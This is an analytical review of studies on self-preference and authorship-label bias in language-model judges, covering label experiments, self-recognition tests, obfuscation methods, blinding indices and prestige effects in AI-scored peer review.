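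The human scores in this regression also provide an outside measure of quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained raters assess each of 5,364 answers to questions and summarising tasks, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers after allowing for quality. Chae and colleagues measured quality only by the ten models' own marks, and they acknowledge that they didn't check their criteria against human ratings. Models may share preferences that people don't, and an outline that suited those preferences would then get high marks for quality. Jung and colleagues' original experiment may show one such preference, since six models picked style constraints about 1.8 times as often as constraints on events.

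The term for family preference also matters because Chae and colleagues' ten judges include two Qwen models. When the larger Qwen model judges the smaller one's outlines, their regression treats those outlines as another model's work. If the larger model favours outlines from both, the comparison understates its bias.

### Own and other labels on the same outline

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judge that an outline was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", without naming a model. They applied both labels to outlines that the judge had made and to outlines that it hadn't, which gives a 2×2 design of true source and label.

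To get pairs of similar quality, the researchers first matched each judge's own outlines with other models' outlines if the judge's blind scores for the two differed by no more than 0.25 on average and no more than 1 point on any criterion. They then kept the 40 closest pairs for each judge. Each judge had written only 30 outlines, so some outlines must appear in more than one pair. With ten judges, 40 pairs each, four combinations and three repetitions, the experiment took 4,800 sessions. Judges saw one outline at a time and never compared the two in a pair.

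| True source | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 | +0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | +0.43 |

The regression has terms for the label, the true source and their interaction, and it adjusts for the judge and the outline. Readers can work out all three terms from the table by starting at 4.48, the average for another model's outline with a correct label.

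- Changing only the label raises the score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale.
- Changing only the true source raises it by 0.02, which is well within chance.
- The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 0.42 − 0.43 = −0.01. It is also within chance.

The label effect is positive on all four criteria, but larger for dimensionality (+0.57) and originality (+0.53) than for tellability (+0.32) and coherence (+0.29). The overall effect holds with or without the disputed exclusion of Llama and Mistral, which raises it slightly, to +0.47.

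The tiny effect of true source does not show whether judges favour their own outlines in general. Each pair consists of outlines that the judge had already scored almost equally, so their scores should be close again. Chae and colleagues rightly treat the result as a check that the matching worked.

The interaction between label and true authorship is more informative. A judge that could distinguish its own outlines from others' might discount false labels, so they would have less effect than true ones. Labels had the same effect whether they were true or false, so nothing suggests that the judges detected the false ones.

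### Raising their own or lowering others'

Chae and colleagues subtracted each outline's blind score from its labelled scores to see how much each label contributed to the 0.43 points. The last column in this table is the difference between the two results.

| Judge | Change under own label | Change under other label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
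| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher marks to outlines labelled as their own than to outlines labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled outlines, six judges gave higher marks under the "own" label and lower marks under the "other" label. Claude and DeepSeek only raised their marks under the "own" label; DeepSeek's small rise under the "other" label was not significant. GPT-5.5 only lowered its marks under the "other" label, and Llama gave lower marks under both. On average, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label took away about 0.28, so most of the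 effect seems to come from lower marks for outlines labelled as another model's.

This split is much less secure than the overall difference, because Chae and colleagues used the same blind scores to choose the pairs and as the baseline. Blind scores are partly luck, even when averaged over three sessions. Suppose a judge usually gives its own outlines 5 and others' outlines 4. To match one of its own at 5, the researchers need another model's outline that also scored about 5. Some of these deserve a 5, but others deserve less and happened to score well. The lucky ones will tend to score lower the second time, even without a label, an effect called regression to the mean.

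For example, such an outline might have a blind score of 5.0 but get 4.8 if it were scored blind again. The judge then gives it 4.9 under the own label and 4.6 under the other label. Measured from 5.0, the changes are −0.1 and −0.4, so the judge seems to lower its scores under both labels. Measured from 4.8, the changes are +0.1 and −0.2, so the judge raises its score under the own label and lowers it under the other. The difference between the labels is 0.3 either way, because both scores are for the same outline and are measured from the same baseline.

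The same problem arises in health research when analysts match groups on their earlier results. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, an article on comparing groups' changes over time, notes that this matching reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

GPT-5.5 may be an example. It scored its own outlines 0.86 points above others', so the outlines matched with its own probably came from the top of the others' range, and their scores were likely to fall when scored again. If a fresh blind scoring had been only 0.16 points lower, GPT-5.5 would have shown +0.14 and −0.18, the same pattern as the six judges whose scores moved in both directions. Grok scored its own outlines lower than others', so any error for Grok is probably in the opposite direction.

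Regression to the mean was probably not large overall. A large effect would have separated the average scores of the two halves of the pairs when the judges scored them again, but these averages differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 points under the same label. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out across ten judges, though, so regression could still have affected the figures for any single judge.

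The labelled prompt also includes the purpose of the selection. In the example that Chae and colleagues print, it describes the selection as "made earlier as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". The blind prompt includes only the information that someone chose the constraints from a larger pool. Given the purpose, a judge may score a list more generously, or be stricter about whether everything fits into one story. Either effect would also shift both labelled scores without changing the difference between them.

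A better baseline would use the labelled prompt with the author left out: "The following selection was made earlier as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative." Judges would score the matched outlines again with this prompt, in sessions mixed at random with the labelled ones. The old blind scores would then serve only to choose the pairs.

### Why the own label might raise scores

The label effect shows that the judges respond to the claim of authorship, but not that they prefer their own work. The label "your own selection" also implies that the judge once chose these 20 constraints as the most useful of 200. A low mark would contradict that choice, so the higher scores may reflect consistency with it. A label such as "a selection whose usefulness you endorsed earlier, made by another model" would test this. If it raised scores as much as the original label, the earlier endorsement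 would be enough to explain the effect.

The label for another's work also mentions a language model, while the label for the judge's own work doesn't. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that both people and judges trusted the same information less when it was labelled as AI-generated. Some of the drop under "another language model" could therefore be a general penalty for AI. Chae and colleagues could have separated this from a penalty for others' work by adding the label "another person's selection". If judges lowered their scores under that label too, they would be marking down anyone else's work, whether human or machine.

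### The same labels on research proposals

Chae and colleagues then repeated the labelled experiment with research proposals, which are much closer to what people ask judges to assess. The ten models each wrote three proposals on each of three topics, ninety in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges scored the proposals blind on scales from 1 to 10, and Chae and colleagues formed 85 pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at most 0.5.

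Labelling an outline as the model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. The label lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. As before, neither the true source nor its interaction with the label had a significant effect.

After adjusting for the longer scale, the overall effect is about a third of the size it was for outlines. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. A proposal gives a judge more information than a list of 20 sentences does, which may reduce the label's influence.

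Feasibility scores fell, although a judge that simply favoured its own work should have raised every score. Perhaps the judges rate proposals that look newer as harder to carry out. But this is the least certain of the significant results. Its p-value is 0.016, and a common correction for testing five scores would require a value below 0.01. The result needs to be replicated with feasibility named in advance as the outcome.

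### Real model names bring in reputation

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on how authorship labels affect judgements. For each of ten titles, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words. The three models then chose the best post for each title and rated all thirty for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They judged the posts without labels, with the true names and with two arrangements of false names.

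Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Taken alone, Claude's results suggest that it favours work labelled as its own.

The results from the other judges make this doubtful. True labels raised the share of votes for Claude's posts by 13.3 percentage points with Claude as the judge, 15 with Gemini and about 11 with ChatGPT. Claude's name helped about as much with the other judges as with Claude, so its reputation is enough to explain the rise. Gemini's name lowered its share of votes, and even Gemini chose its own posts only 11.3% of the time when it saw the true names. If Gemini does prefer itself, the poor reputation of its name hides that preference.

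Researchers can therefore use real names to study self-preference if they have several judges. They measure how much a model's name raises the scores that model gives its own texts, then subtract how much the name raises other judges' scores for the same texts. For Claude, the difference is 13.3 minus about 13, or almost zero.

Saraf and colleagues' data are too limited for a firm conclusion. There are only ten titles, and the three shares must add up to 100%, so some of Claude's gain follows from Gemini's loss. They also give two figures, 45.3% and 12.0%, for how often Gemini chose its own posts without labels. Their ratings out of 10 moved much less than the votes, by the equivalent of at most 1.2 points, because a small change in quality ratings can change which post comes first.

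Popov's second study also used real names, but put them in filenames. When scoring texts by its own family, Gemini 4 Argon gave 0.16 points more out of 10 if the filename had its family's name rather than a rival's. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each gave only about 0.02 more, and Claude's difference could be due to chance. These effects are much smaller than the 0.43 points out of 7 that Chae and colleagues found, perhaps because a filename is a weaker cue than a sentence telling the judge that the work is its own.

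## Judges that recognise text when no author is named

In Popov's second study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each gave higher marks to texts from its own model family, even when no author was named. A judge may do this because it recognises its own writing, which researchers call self-recognition. It may also favour a familiar style without connecting it with any author, or favour a text that gives the same answer it would have given. Another possible explanation is that the texts were better.

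Even when the author's name is removed, a judge can give an answer a high mark because the answer is good, because the judge recognises it, because it is familiar, or because the judge agrees with it. Quality is a good reason for a high mark, but recognition and familiarity are not. Agreement is harder to classify, because a judge has to use its own beliefs to decide whether an answer is right.

### Recognition in early judges

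*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early attempt to connect self-recognition with self-preference. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. These models are now obsolete, but later researchers have built on the design.

The judge received an article with two unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and a separate prompt asked which it had written. The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer and averaged it over both orders of the summaries. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the summaries were swapped, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

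A recognition score of 0.5 means that the judge can't recognise its own summaries, and a preference score of 0.5 means that it doesn't prefer them. GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN. For preference, it scored 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN. The recognition scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were all between 0.48 and 0.54.

Judges were worse at recognising their own summaries when they saw only one at a time. When asked whether they had written a summary, only GPT-4 could distinguish its own to any useful degree, and even GPT-4 almost always answered no. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes regardless of who had written the summary.

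Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 XSUM articles, GPT-3.5's recognition score on the other XSUM articles rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. On CNN articles, which were not part of this training, recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and preference from 0.43 to 0.75. The researchers had not trained the model to prefer its own summaries, so they take this as evidence that recognition causes preference. They report accuracy above 90% for Llama 2 as well, but its average recognition scores in their table range only from 0.45 to 0.79.

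The scores may match for a simpler reason. Both prompts have the same layout and require the answer "1" or "2", so the model may have carried a habit from the question it was trained on over to the other. One of the controls gives some evidence for this. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to choose the longer of two CNN summaries, it scored 0.17 for recognition and 0.19 for preference on CNN articles. If its own summaries were usually the shorter ones, it may have kept choosing the longer summary whatever the question was. Panickssery and colleagues see the controls as support for their hypothesis, because recognition and preference still rise and fall together, but they accept that they haven't proved causation.

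They also added author labels to the summaries, first correct and then swapped. The scores below show how strongly each judge preferred the summary it had actually written.

| Judge and articles | True labels | No labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

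On XSUM, reversing the labels reversed both judges' preferences. On CNN, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries almost as strongly when the label credited them to someone else. Removing the true labels from the CNN summaries would have reduced the preference only from 0.94 to 0.91.

The CNN result doesn't show that GPT-4 was biased, because nobody had measured the quality of the summaries and GPT-4's may have been the best. Panickssery and colleagues give an indirect argument for bias. When two models judge the same pairs of summaries, their self-preference scores add up to more than 1, so on some articles each model must prefer its own summary, and at least one of them must be wrong.

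### Changing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to make a judge's writing harder to recognise. They used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of about 4,200 words, so they knew which answers were right. Their five main judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.

Each model answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions and gave a short reason for each answer. A judge then saw the passage, the question and two models' answers, and chose the answer it thought was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one right answer, and dropped any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

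The most useful cases are those where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right. If the judge still chooses its own answer, quality can't justify the choice, and researchers call this harmful self-preference. The three larger judges (both Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3) were much less accurate in these cases than overall. In separate sessions, the judges tried to identify their own answers. The correlation between a judge claiming a wrong answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

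To disguise the judge's answer, a separate model replaced two of its words with synonyms. It avoided very common words and words from the question. The judges then chose their own wrong answers less often. Mahbub and Feng also give figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Chose the rival's right answer: before | After | Recognised own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
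| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The swap produced a small improvement, but Kimi still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognition fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, and Mistral improved the most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers before the swap. These results cast doubt on the theory that the swap works by preventing recognition.

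The synonyms might also have made the answers worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng gave the same pairs to judges that had written neither answer, and those judges' verdicts changed much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, with five people judging each pair, and found no difference in quality.

These checks make a loss of quality unlikely, but they don't separate recognition from familiarity. A model tends to write the words to which it assigns the highest probability, so swapping in a synonym makes its answer less typical of it. The judge could favour the answer less for that reason alone, without identifying its author.

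A judge that favours its own answers less after the swap will also reject some that are correct. Across all the questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Mahbub and Feng changed only the judge's own answer and acknowledge that they haven't tested changing both answers.

### When both answers sound like the judge

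Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose when Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They tried this because, if style helps a judge to favour itself, removing the difference in style should reduce self-preference more than changing two words would.

They attribute this to "shared belief". The two answers still give different options, one of which the judge originally chose. With no difference in style to go on, the judge picks the answer it agrees with and also names it as its own. A reader's comment on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a forum post summarising the 2024 study, describes the same mechanism. To mark an answer, a judge has to work out the question for itself, and two runs of one model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models. The same would happen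 if one person answered a question and marked it later.

Some apparent self-recognition may therefore be agreement with an answer. A judge asked which of two answers it wrote can solve the question again and pick the one that matches its new answer, without knowing anything about its own style.

The return of self-preference also shows a limit of rewriting, which can hide word choice and sentence structure, but hiding the answer would destroy what the judge is supposed to assess. Story constraints avoid the style problem because no judge wrote them, but most tasks need prose. For those tasks, the best an experimenter can do is have a third model rewrite every text, as Chae and colleagues did with their research proposals, and accept that a judge may still favour ideas like its own.

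Poor paraphrases are another possible explanation. The people who checked the answers mainly tested the synonym swaps, and a judge that disagrees with an answer may weaken it when paraphrasing.

Mahbub and Feng tried to put a judge's preference for its own style in conflict with its belief about the answer by swapping who wrote the reasoning for each option. The judge's wrong option now came with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's right option came with reasoning written by the judge. The three larger judges chose the right option more often than before, which suggests that their own writing could outweigh their original choice. The two smaller judges became less accurate. However, larger models probably also argue better, so the larger judges may have chosen the right option because it now had a stronger argument.

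Programs provide a cleaner test, because a computer can check that a rewritten program still gives the same output. Mahbub and Feng had a separate model restyle incorrect programs that two Llama judges had written, and discarded the 2% whose output changed. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its incorrect programs with GPT-3.5's correct ones, restyling raised its accuracy from 23% to 55%, while its recognition score stayed at about 14%. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and GPT-4o as the rival, recognition fell from 26% to 17% and accuracy didn't change. Judging by the percentages, the first comparison used only about 22 programs and the second about 43, so chance may explain part of this, but recognition and preference don't always change together.

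### Better answers and harder questions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *Beyond the Surface*, argue in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that strong judges prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are right. They had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven rivals in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, but also identified the right answer more often. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, its choice was correct 97% of the time.

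Yet the same judge chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong and the rival was right. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is better than its rival's on 95 problems and worse on 5, and the judge chooses its own answer on 90 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. Then 90 of the 94 choices it makes in its own favour are correct (96%), but it still chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where the rival's is better.

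Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubt that even these undeserved votes show favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a problem is likely to have trouble marking it, and might choose a wrong answer whoever had written it. They test this with a control that removes the judge's own work from the comparison:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a second model got right.
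2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model that also got the question wrong. Put its answer in place of the judge's, keep the right answer as it was, and record the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer. If several models got the question wrong, average over them.
4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the probability in step 2.
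5. Average the differences over all such questions and test whether the result is above zero.

For open-ended tasks such as translation, a panel of other models decides which of two answers is better.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% and other models' wrong answers 42.1%, so only the 23.3-point difference can count as self-preference. On QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5% and other models' 41.1%. It therefore favoured other models' wrong answers over its own, although it had appeared to favour itself before the control.

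Roytburg and colleagues report that the control removes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference over 37,448 comparisons. With it, about half of their results are no longer statistically significant.

The 89.6% matches the unweighted average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset in the paper's table, leaving out four with GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the judge. It is therefore not a share of one total, and a judge with 20 wrong answers counts as much as one with more than 2,000. Judges that were harder on themselves count as reductions of over 100%, which hides some of the bias in others. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

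The remaining self-preference is concentrated in the larger judges. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20.0 points in mathematics, 19.3 in general knowledge and 10.3 in programming, while the smallest Llama model showed no self-preference in any of the three. On QuALITY, the self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B disappeared, while that of Llama 4 Scout fell from 35.3 points to 6.5. Mahbub and Feng had also found harmful self-preference only in their larger judges, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The published reanalysis doesn't include Llama 4 Maverick or DeepSeek-V3, the two strongest of the original five judges.

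The control depends on the quality of the replacement answers. GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by about 18 points on CNN and 23 on XSUM. But the replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may well have been better than GPT-4's losing summaries. Across all judges and datasets, stronger judges did tend to have stronger replacements (a correlation of 0.85).

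Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B's self-preference after the control rose from 9.4 points without reasoning to 18.9 with it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A replacement answer can be wrong in a different way from the judge's. If the judge wrote 12 and the third model wrote 15, the judge may work out 12 again and vote for its own answer because the two match. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer, and found similar results with more uncertainty. This suggests that agreement doesn't explain all of the remaining effect, but it doesn't show how much is due to style.

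A stronger test would vary the answer and the style independently. For each question that the judge got wrong, the experimenter would take the judge's wrong answer and a different wrong answer, and write each in the judge's style and in another model's. The judge would compare each of the four versions with the same right answer. The table gives made-up probabilities that the judge would vote for the wrong answer under each explanation.

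| Explanation | Judge's answer, judge's style | Judge's answer, other style | Different answer, judge's style | Different answer, other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Agreement | 55% | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Familiar style | 55% | 35% | 55% | 35% |

Real results would probably be a mixture. People or other judges would also need to confirm that the versions argue equally well, since a preference for the better-argued version would otherwise look like an effect of style.

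A judge may favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own or because it prefers a familiar style, and both explanations predict the same pattern when no author is named. Labels could help to separate them, because telling the judge that another model wrote the text should remove much of a preference based on recognition but less of one based on style. GPT-4's choices on CNN hardly changed when the labels were reversed, which fits the style explanation, although the result would have been the same if GPT-4's summaries were better.

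### Asking the judge who wrote the text

Whatever causes self-preference, an experimenter can check whether a judge can identify the author. The simplest way is to ask, but only after the verdict, because asking earlier would draw the judge's attention to authorship during marking.

If the judge is asked who wrote a text in the same session, after marking it, the verdict may influence the guess. A judge that has just given a high mark may be more willing to claim the text as its own. Medical trials have a similar problem when patients guess their treatment from how well they feel. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, recommend asking before the treatment has had time to work. With a language model, the experimenter can ask in a separate session that contains no verdict. This gives a cleaner measure of whether the judge can recognise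 the text, but doesn't show whether it did so while marking.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, explain how trialists turn such guesses into a number. Bang's blinding index, which Bang and others proposed in 2004, is:

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to +1, when every guess is right, and zero is ideal. Suppose a judge reads 100 of its own texts and guesses whether it or another model wrote each one. It is right 62 times, wrong 23 times and answers "don't know" 15 times. The index is (62 − 23) / 100 = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.55. Clinical trial researchers sometimes treat values below 0.2, or more leniently 0.3, as acceptable, and this judge exceeds both limits. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these limits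 ad hoc and prefer to report the estimate with its interval.

The "don't know" answers count in the total, so they pull the index towards zero. Without them, the index would be 39/85, or 0.46. These answers are hard to interpret. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, an article on imperfectly blinded trials, points out that they may express caution rather than ignorance. Their number also depends on how the question is asked. In a heart trial that Petroff and colleagues describe, 29% of patients at one site answered "don't know" and 72% at another. A study of judges should therefore fix the wording in advance and use it for every judge.

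The index assumes that a judge with no information would guess each author equally often, so the question should offer two authors. With ten equally likely authors, a judge guessing at random would be right 10% of the time and score −0.8.

Even with two authors, a judge may favour one answer. Suppose the judge above also reads 100 texts by other models and claims 62 of them, disowns 23 and answers "don't know" to 15. It claims texts equally often whoever wrote them, so it does not recognise its own, and the 0.39 was misleading. The opposite bias, which GPT-4 showed when it denied writing almost everything, would hide real recognition.

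Petroff and colleagues solve this by comparing the two groups directly. Here the judge labels 62% of its own texts and 62% of the others as its own, a difference of zero. If it had labelled only 20% of the others as its own, the difference would be 0.42 and the blinding would have failed. In one acupuncture trial they cite, 75% of patients given real acupuncture and 80% of those given a sham version thought theirs was real. Bang's index was 0.50 in the real acupuncture group and −0.60 in the sham group, although the patients plainly couldn't tell the treatments apart.

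A judge can pass this test and still favour its own texts. To name itself as the author, a model has to connect the text with its own writing, but it can prefer the text just because the wording is familiar. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference and self-recognition separately for this reason. Chen and colleagues also list familiar style among the likely causes of self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B may be an example, since restyling programs changed its verdicts but not its ability to identify its own work.

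The blinding check needs a style check as well, because a judge may favour its own style even when it cannot identify the author. A third model can rewrite every text, and the judge can score the originals and the rewritten versions in separate sessions. If the judge's preference for its own texts shrinks after rewriting while other judges' scores stay the same, style was part of the cause.

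## Research papers with the authors' names removed

Removing the names from a research paper doesn't always hide who wrote it. The paper may cite its authors' earlier work, name their colleagues in the acknowledgements, or continue a project that only a few people work on. It may also have been in the judge model's training data. How much this matters depends on how strongly names affect the verdict. The largest test of that effect uses economics papers.

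### Famous economists and invented ones

For *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) took 330 papers from 110 economics journals and removed the author and journal names. They made 27 versions of each paper. Ten versions each named a different prominent economist, ten named an invented person, six named only an institution, and one was blind. Half of the prominent economists and half of the invented people were women.

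Four judges, all now several generations old, each rated every version once, giving 8,910 ratings per judge. They were prompted to act as reviewers for a top-five economics journal and choose a rating from 1 ("definite reject") to 6 ("accept as is"). The table shows how much each label changed the rating compared with the blind version's.

| Label | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | LLaMA 3.3 70B |
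|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent man | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Prominent woman | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Invented man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
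| Nanyang, Singapore | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Chulalongkorn, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Every judge except Claude rated papers higher when they carried a prominent author's name. A prominent man's name raised GPT-4o mini's rating by 0.39 points, more than the 0.30-point gap between papers in journals ranked 51st to 75th and papers in the top 25.

The invented names serve as placebos. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' regression table shows that these names had small, statistically significant effects, although they write that there were none. GPT-4o mini gave slightly higher ratings under both invented men's and women's names, and Claude gave slightly lower ratings under invented women's names. Subtracting the placebo effect leaves about 0.31 of the 0.39 points that GPT-4o mini added for a prominent man's name, and 0.19 of the 0.29 it added for a prominent woman's.

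All four judges rated papers higher under prominent men's names than under prominent women's, by 0.05 to 0.10 points. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the gap was statistically significant for GPT-4o mini, Gemma and LLaMA, and call it a penalty for top female authors. But a judge that marked women down should also have given lower ratings under invented women's names, and the gap between invented men's and women's names was at most 0.03 points with any judge. The gap between the prominent names may exist because the five men are more famous than the five women. Matching the two groups by citations would help test this.

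*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) also found strong favouritism towards highly ranked institutions and smaller gender effects. The biases were larger in "soft ratings", which use the probability that a judge gives to each possible score instead of only the score it prints. For example, a judge might print 4 for two versions of a paper but give 5 a much higher probability for one of them, a difference that a study would miss if it recorded only the printed scores.

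None of the 27 versions in the economics study carried the real authors' names. Using the names of ten of the most famous people in a discipline shows how much fame can affect judgements, but most submissions come from people a judge has barely heard of. The experiment therefore can't show how much hiding authors' names would change a typical journal's decisions.

Famous names also influence human reviewers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a field experiment in which 3,300 potential reviewers received the same finance manuscript, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw the little-known researcher's name.

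### Famous names and added text

Naming an author also makes the prompt longer, which could itself change the score. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) tried to separate the effect of new information about an author from the effect of a name already familiar from the model's training. They used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score abstracts in computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. Each abstract received ten scores from 1 to 5, for qualities such as clarity and originality.

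The first two experiments used 100 abstracts per field. The baseline prompt gave the first author's name, and the other prompts added a fake CV that made the author look distinguished or undistinguished. The third experiment used 200 abstracts per field and compared a prompt with no author to one that named a famous researcher in that field.

Weak CVs changed the scores most often, followed by famous names, while strong CVs had the smallest effects. Llama 3 8B was the least affected overall, but it had also written the CVs, so it may have responded to them differently than to CVs from another source.

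The design doesn't fully separate the effect of fame from the effect of adding text, because a CV adds text and also tells the judge how successful the author is. A passage of the same length on an irrelevant subject, such as the history of the university's buildings, would show how much added text alone changes the score. The third experiment also needed invented names as placebos.

Neutral text would also have helped with another problem. Many abstracts already had top marks at baseline, so their scores could not rise. Sajeva and Merialdo therefore based their detailed analysis of strong CVs and famous names on the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts, and their analysis of weak CVs on the highest-scoring tenth. Selecting abstracts this way would exaggerate all three effects through regression to the mean.

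Sajeva and Merialdo ran every experiment twice and got identical scores, but this doesn't rule out chance. They had set the models to choose the most probable output each time, so the same prompt should give the same score. A trivial change to the prompt could still raise a borderline abstract from 3 to 4.

### Four ways to redact a paper

Suppose an economist named Ruth Almond writes, "We extend our earlier estimates (Almond, 2021)." An experimenter who wants to hide Almond's identity can delete her name, replace it with a marker or an invented name, or remove every clue to who she is.

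| Method | Result | Clues that remain | Damage to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the name | "We extend our earlier estimates (2021)." | Affiliation, acknowledgements, title of the 2021 paper | Gaps and broken sentences |
| Use a marker | "We extend our earlier estimates (XXXX, 2021)." | The same, plus the number of authors | The paper looks censored |
| Invent a name | "We extend our earlier estimates (Marsh, 2021)." | The same as with deletion | The paper gains a false author and a false reference |
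| Remove every clue | "We extend earlier estimates." | Topic, methods, data and style | Claims lose their support |

Deleting the authors' names is the easiest method, but it leaves the title of Almond's 2021 paper in the reference list. A judge that recognizes that paper can work out who "we" refers to in the text.

Replacing an author's name with a marker keeps the sentence complete. However, if the same marker appears in the byline and the references, it reveals which earlier papers that author wrote. The marker may also lead the judge to treat the paper as a journal submission under anonymous review and hold it to a stricter standard than a published article.

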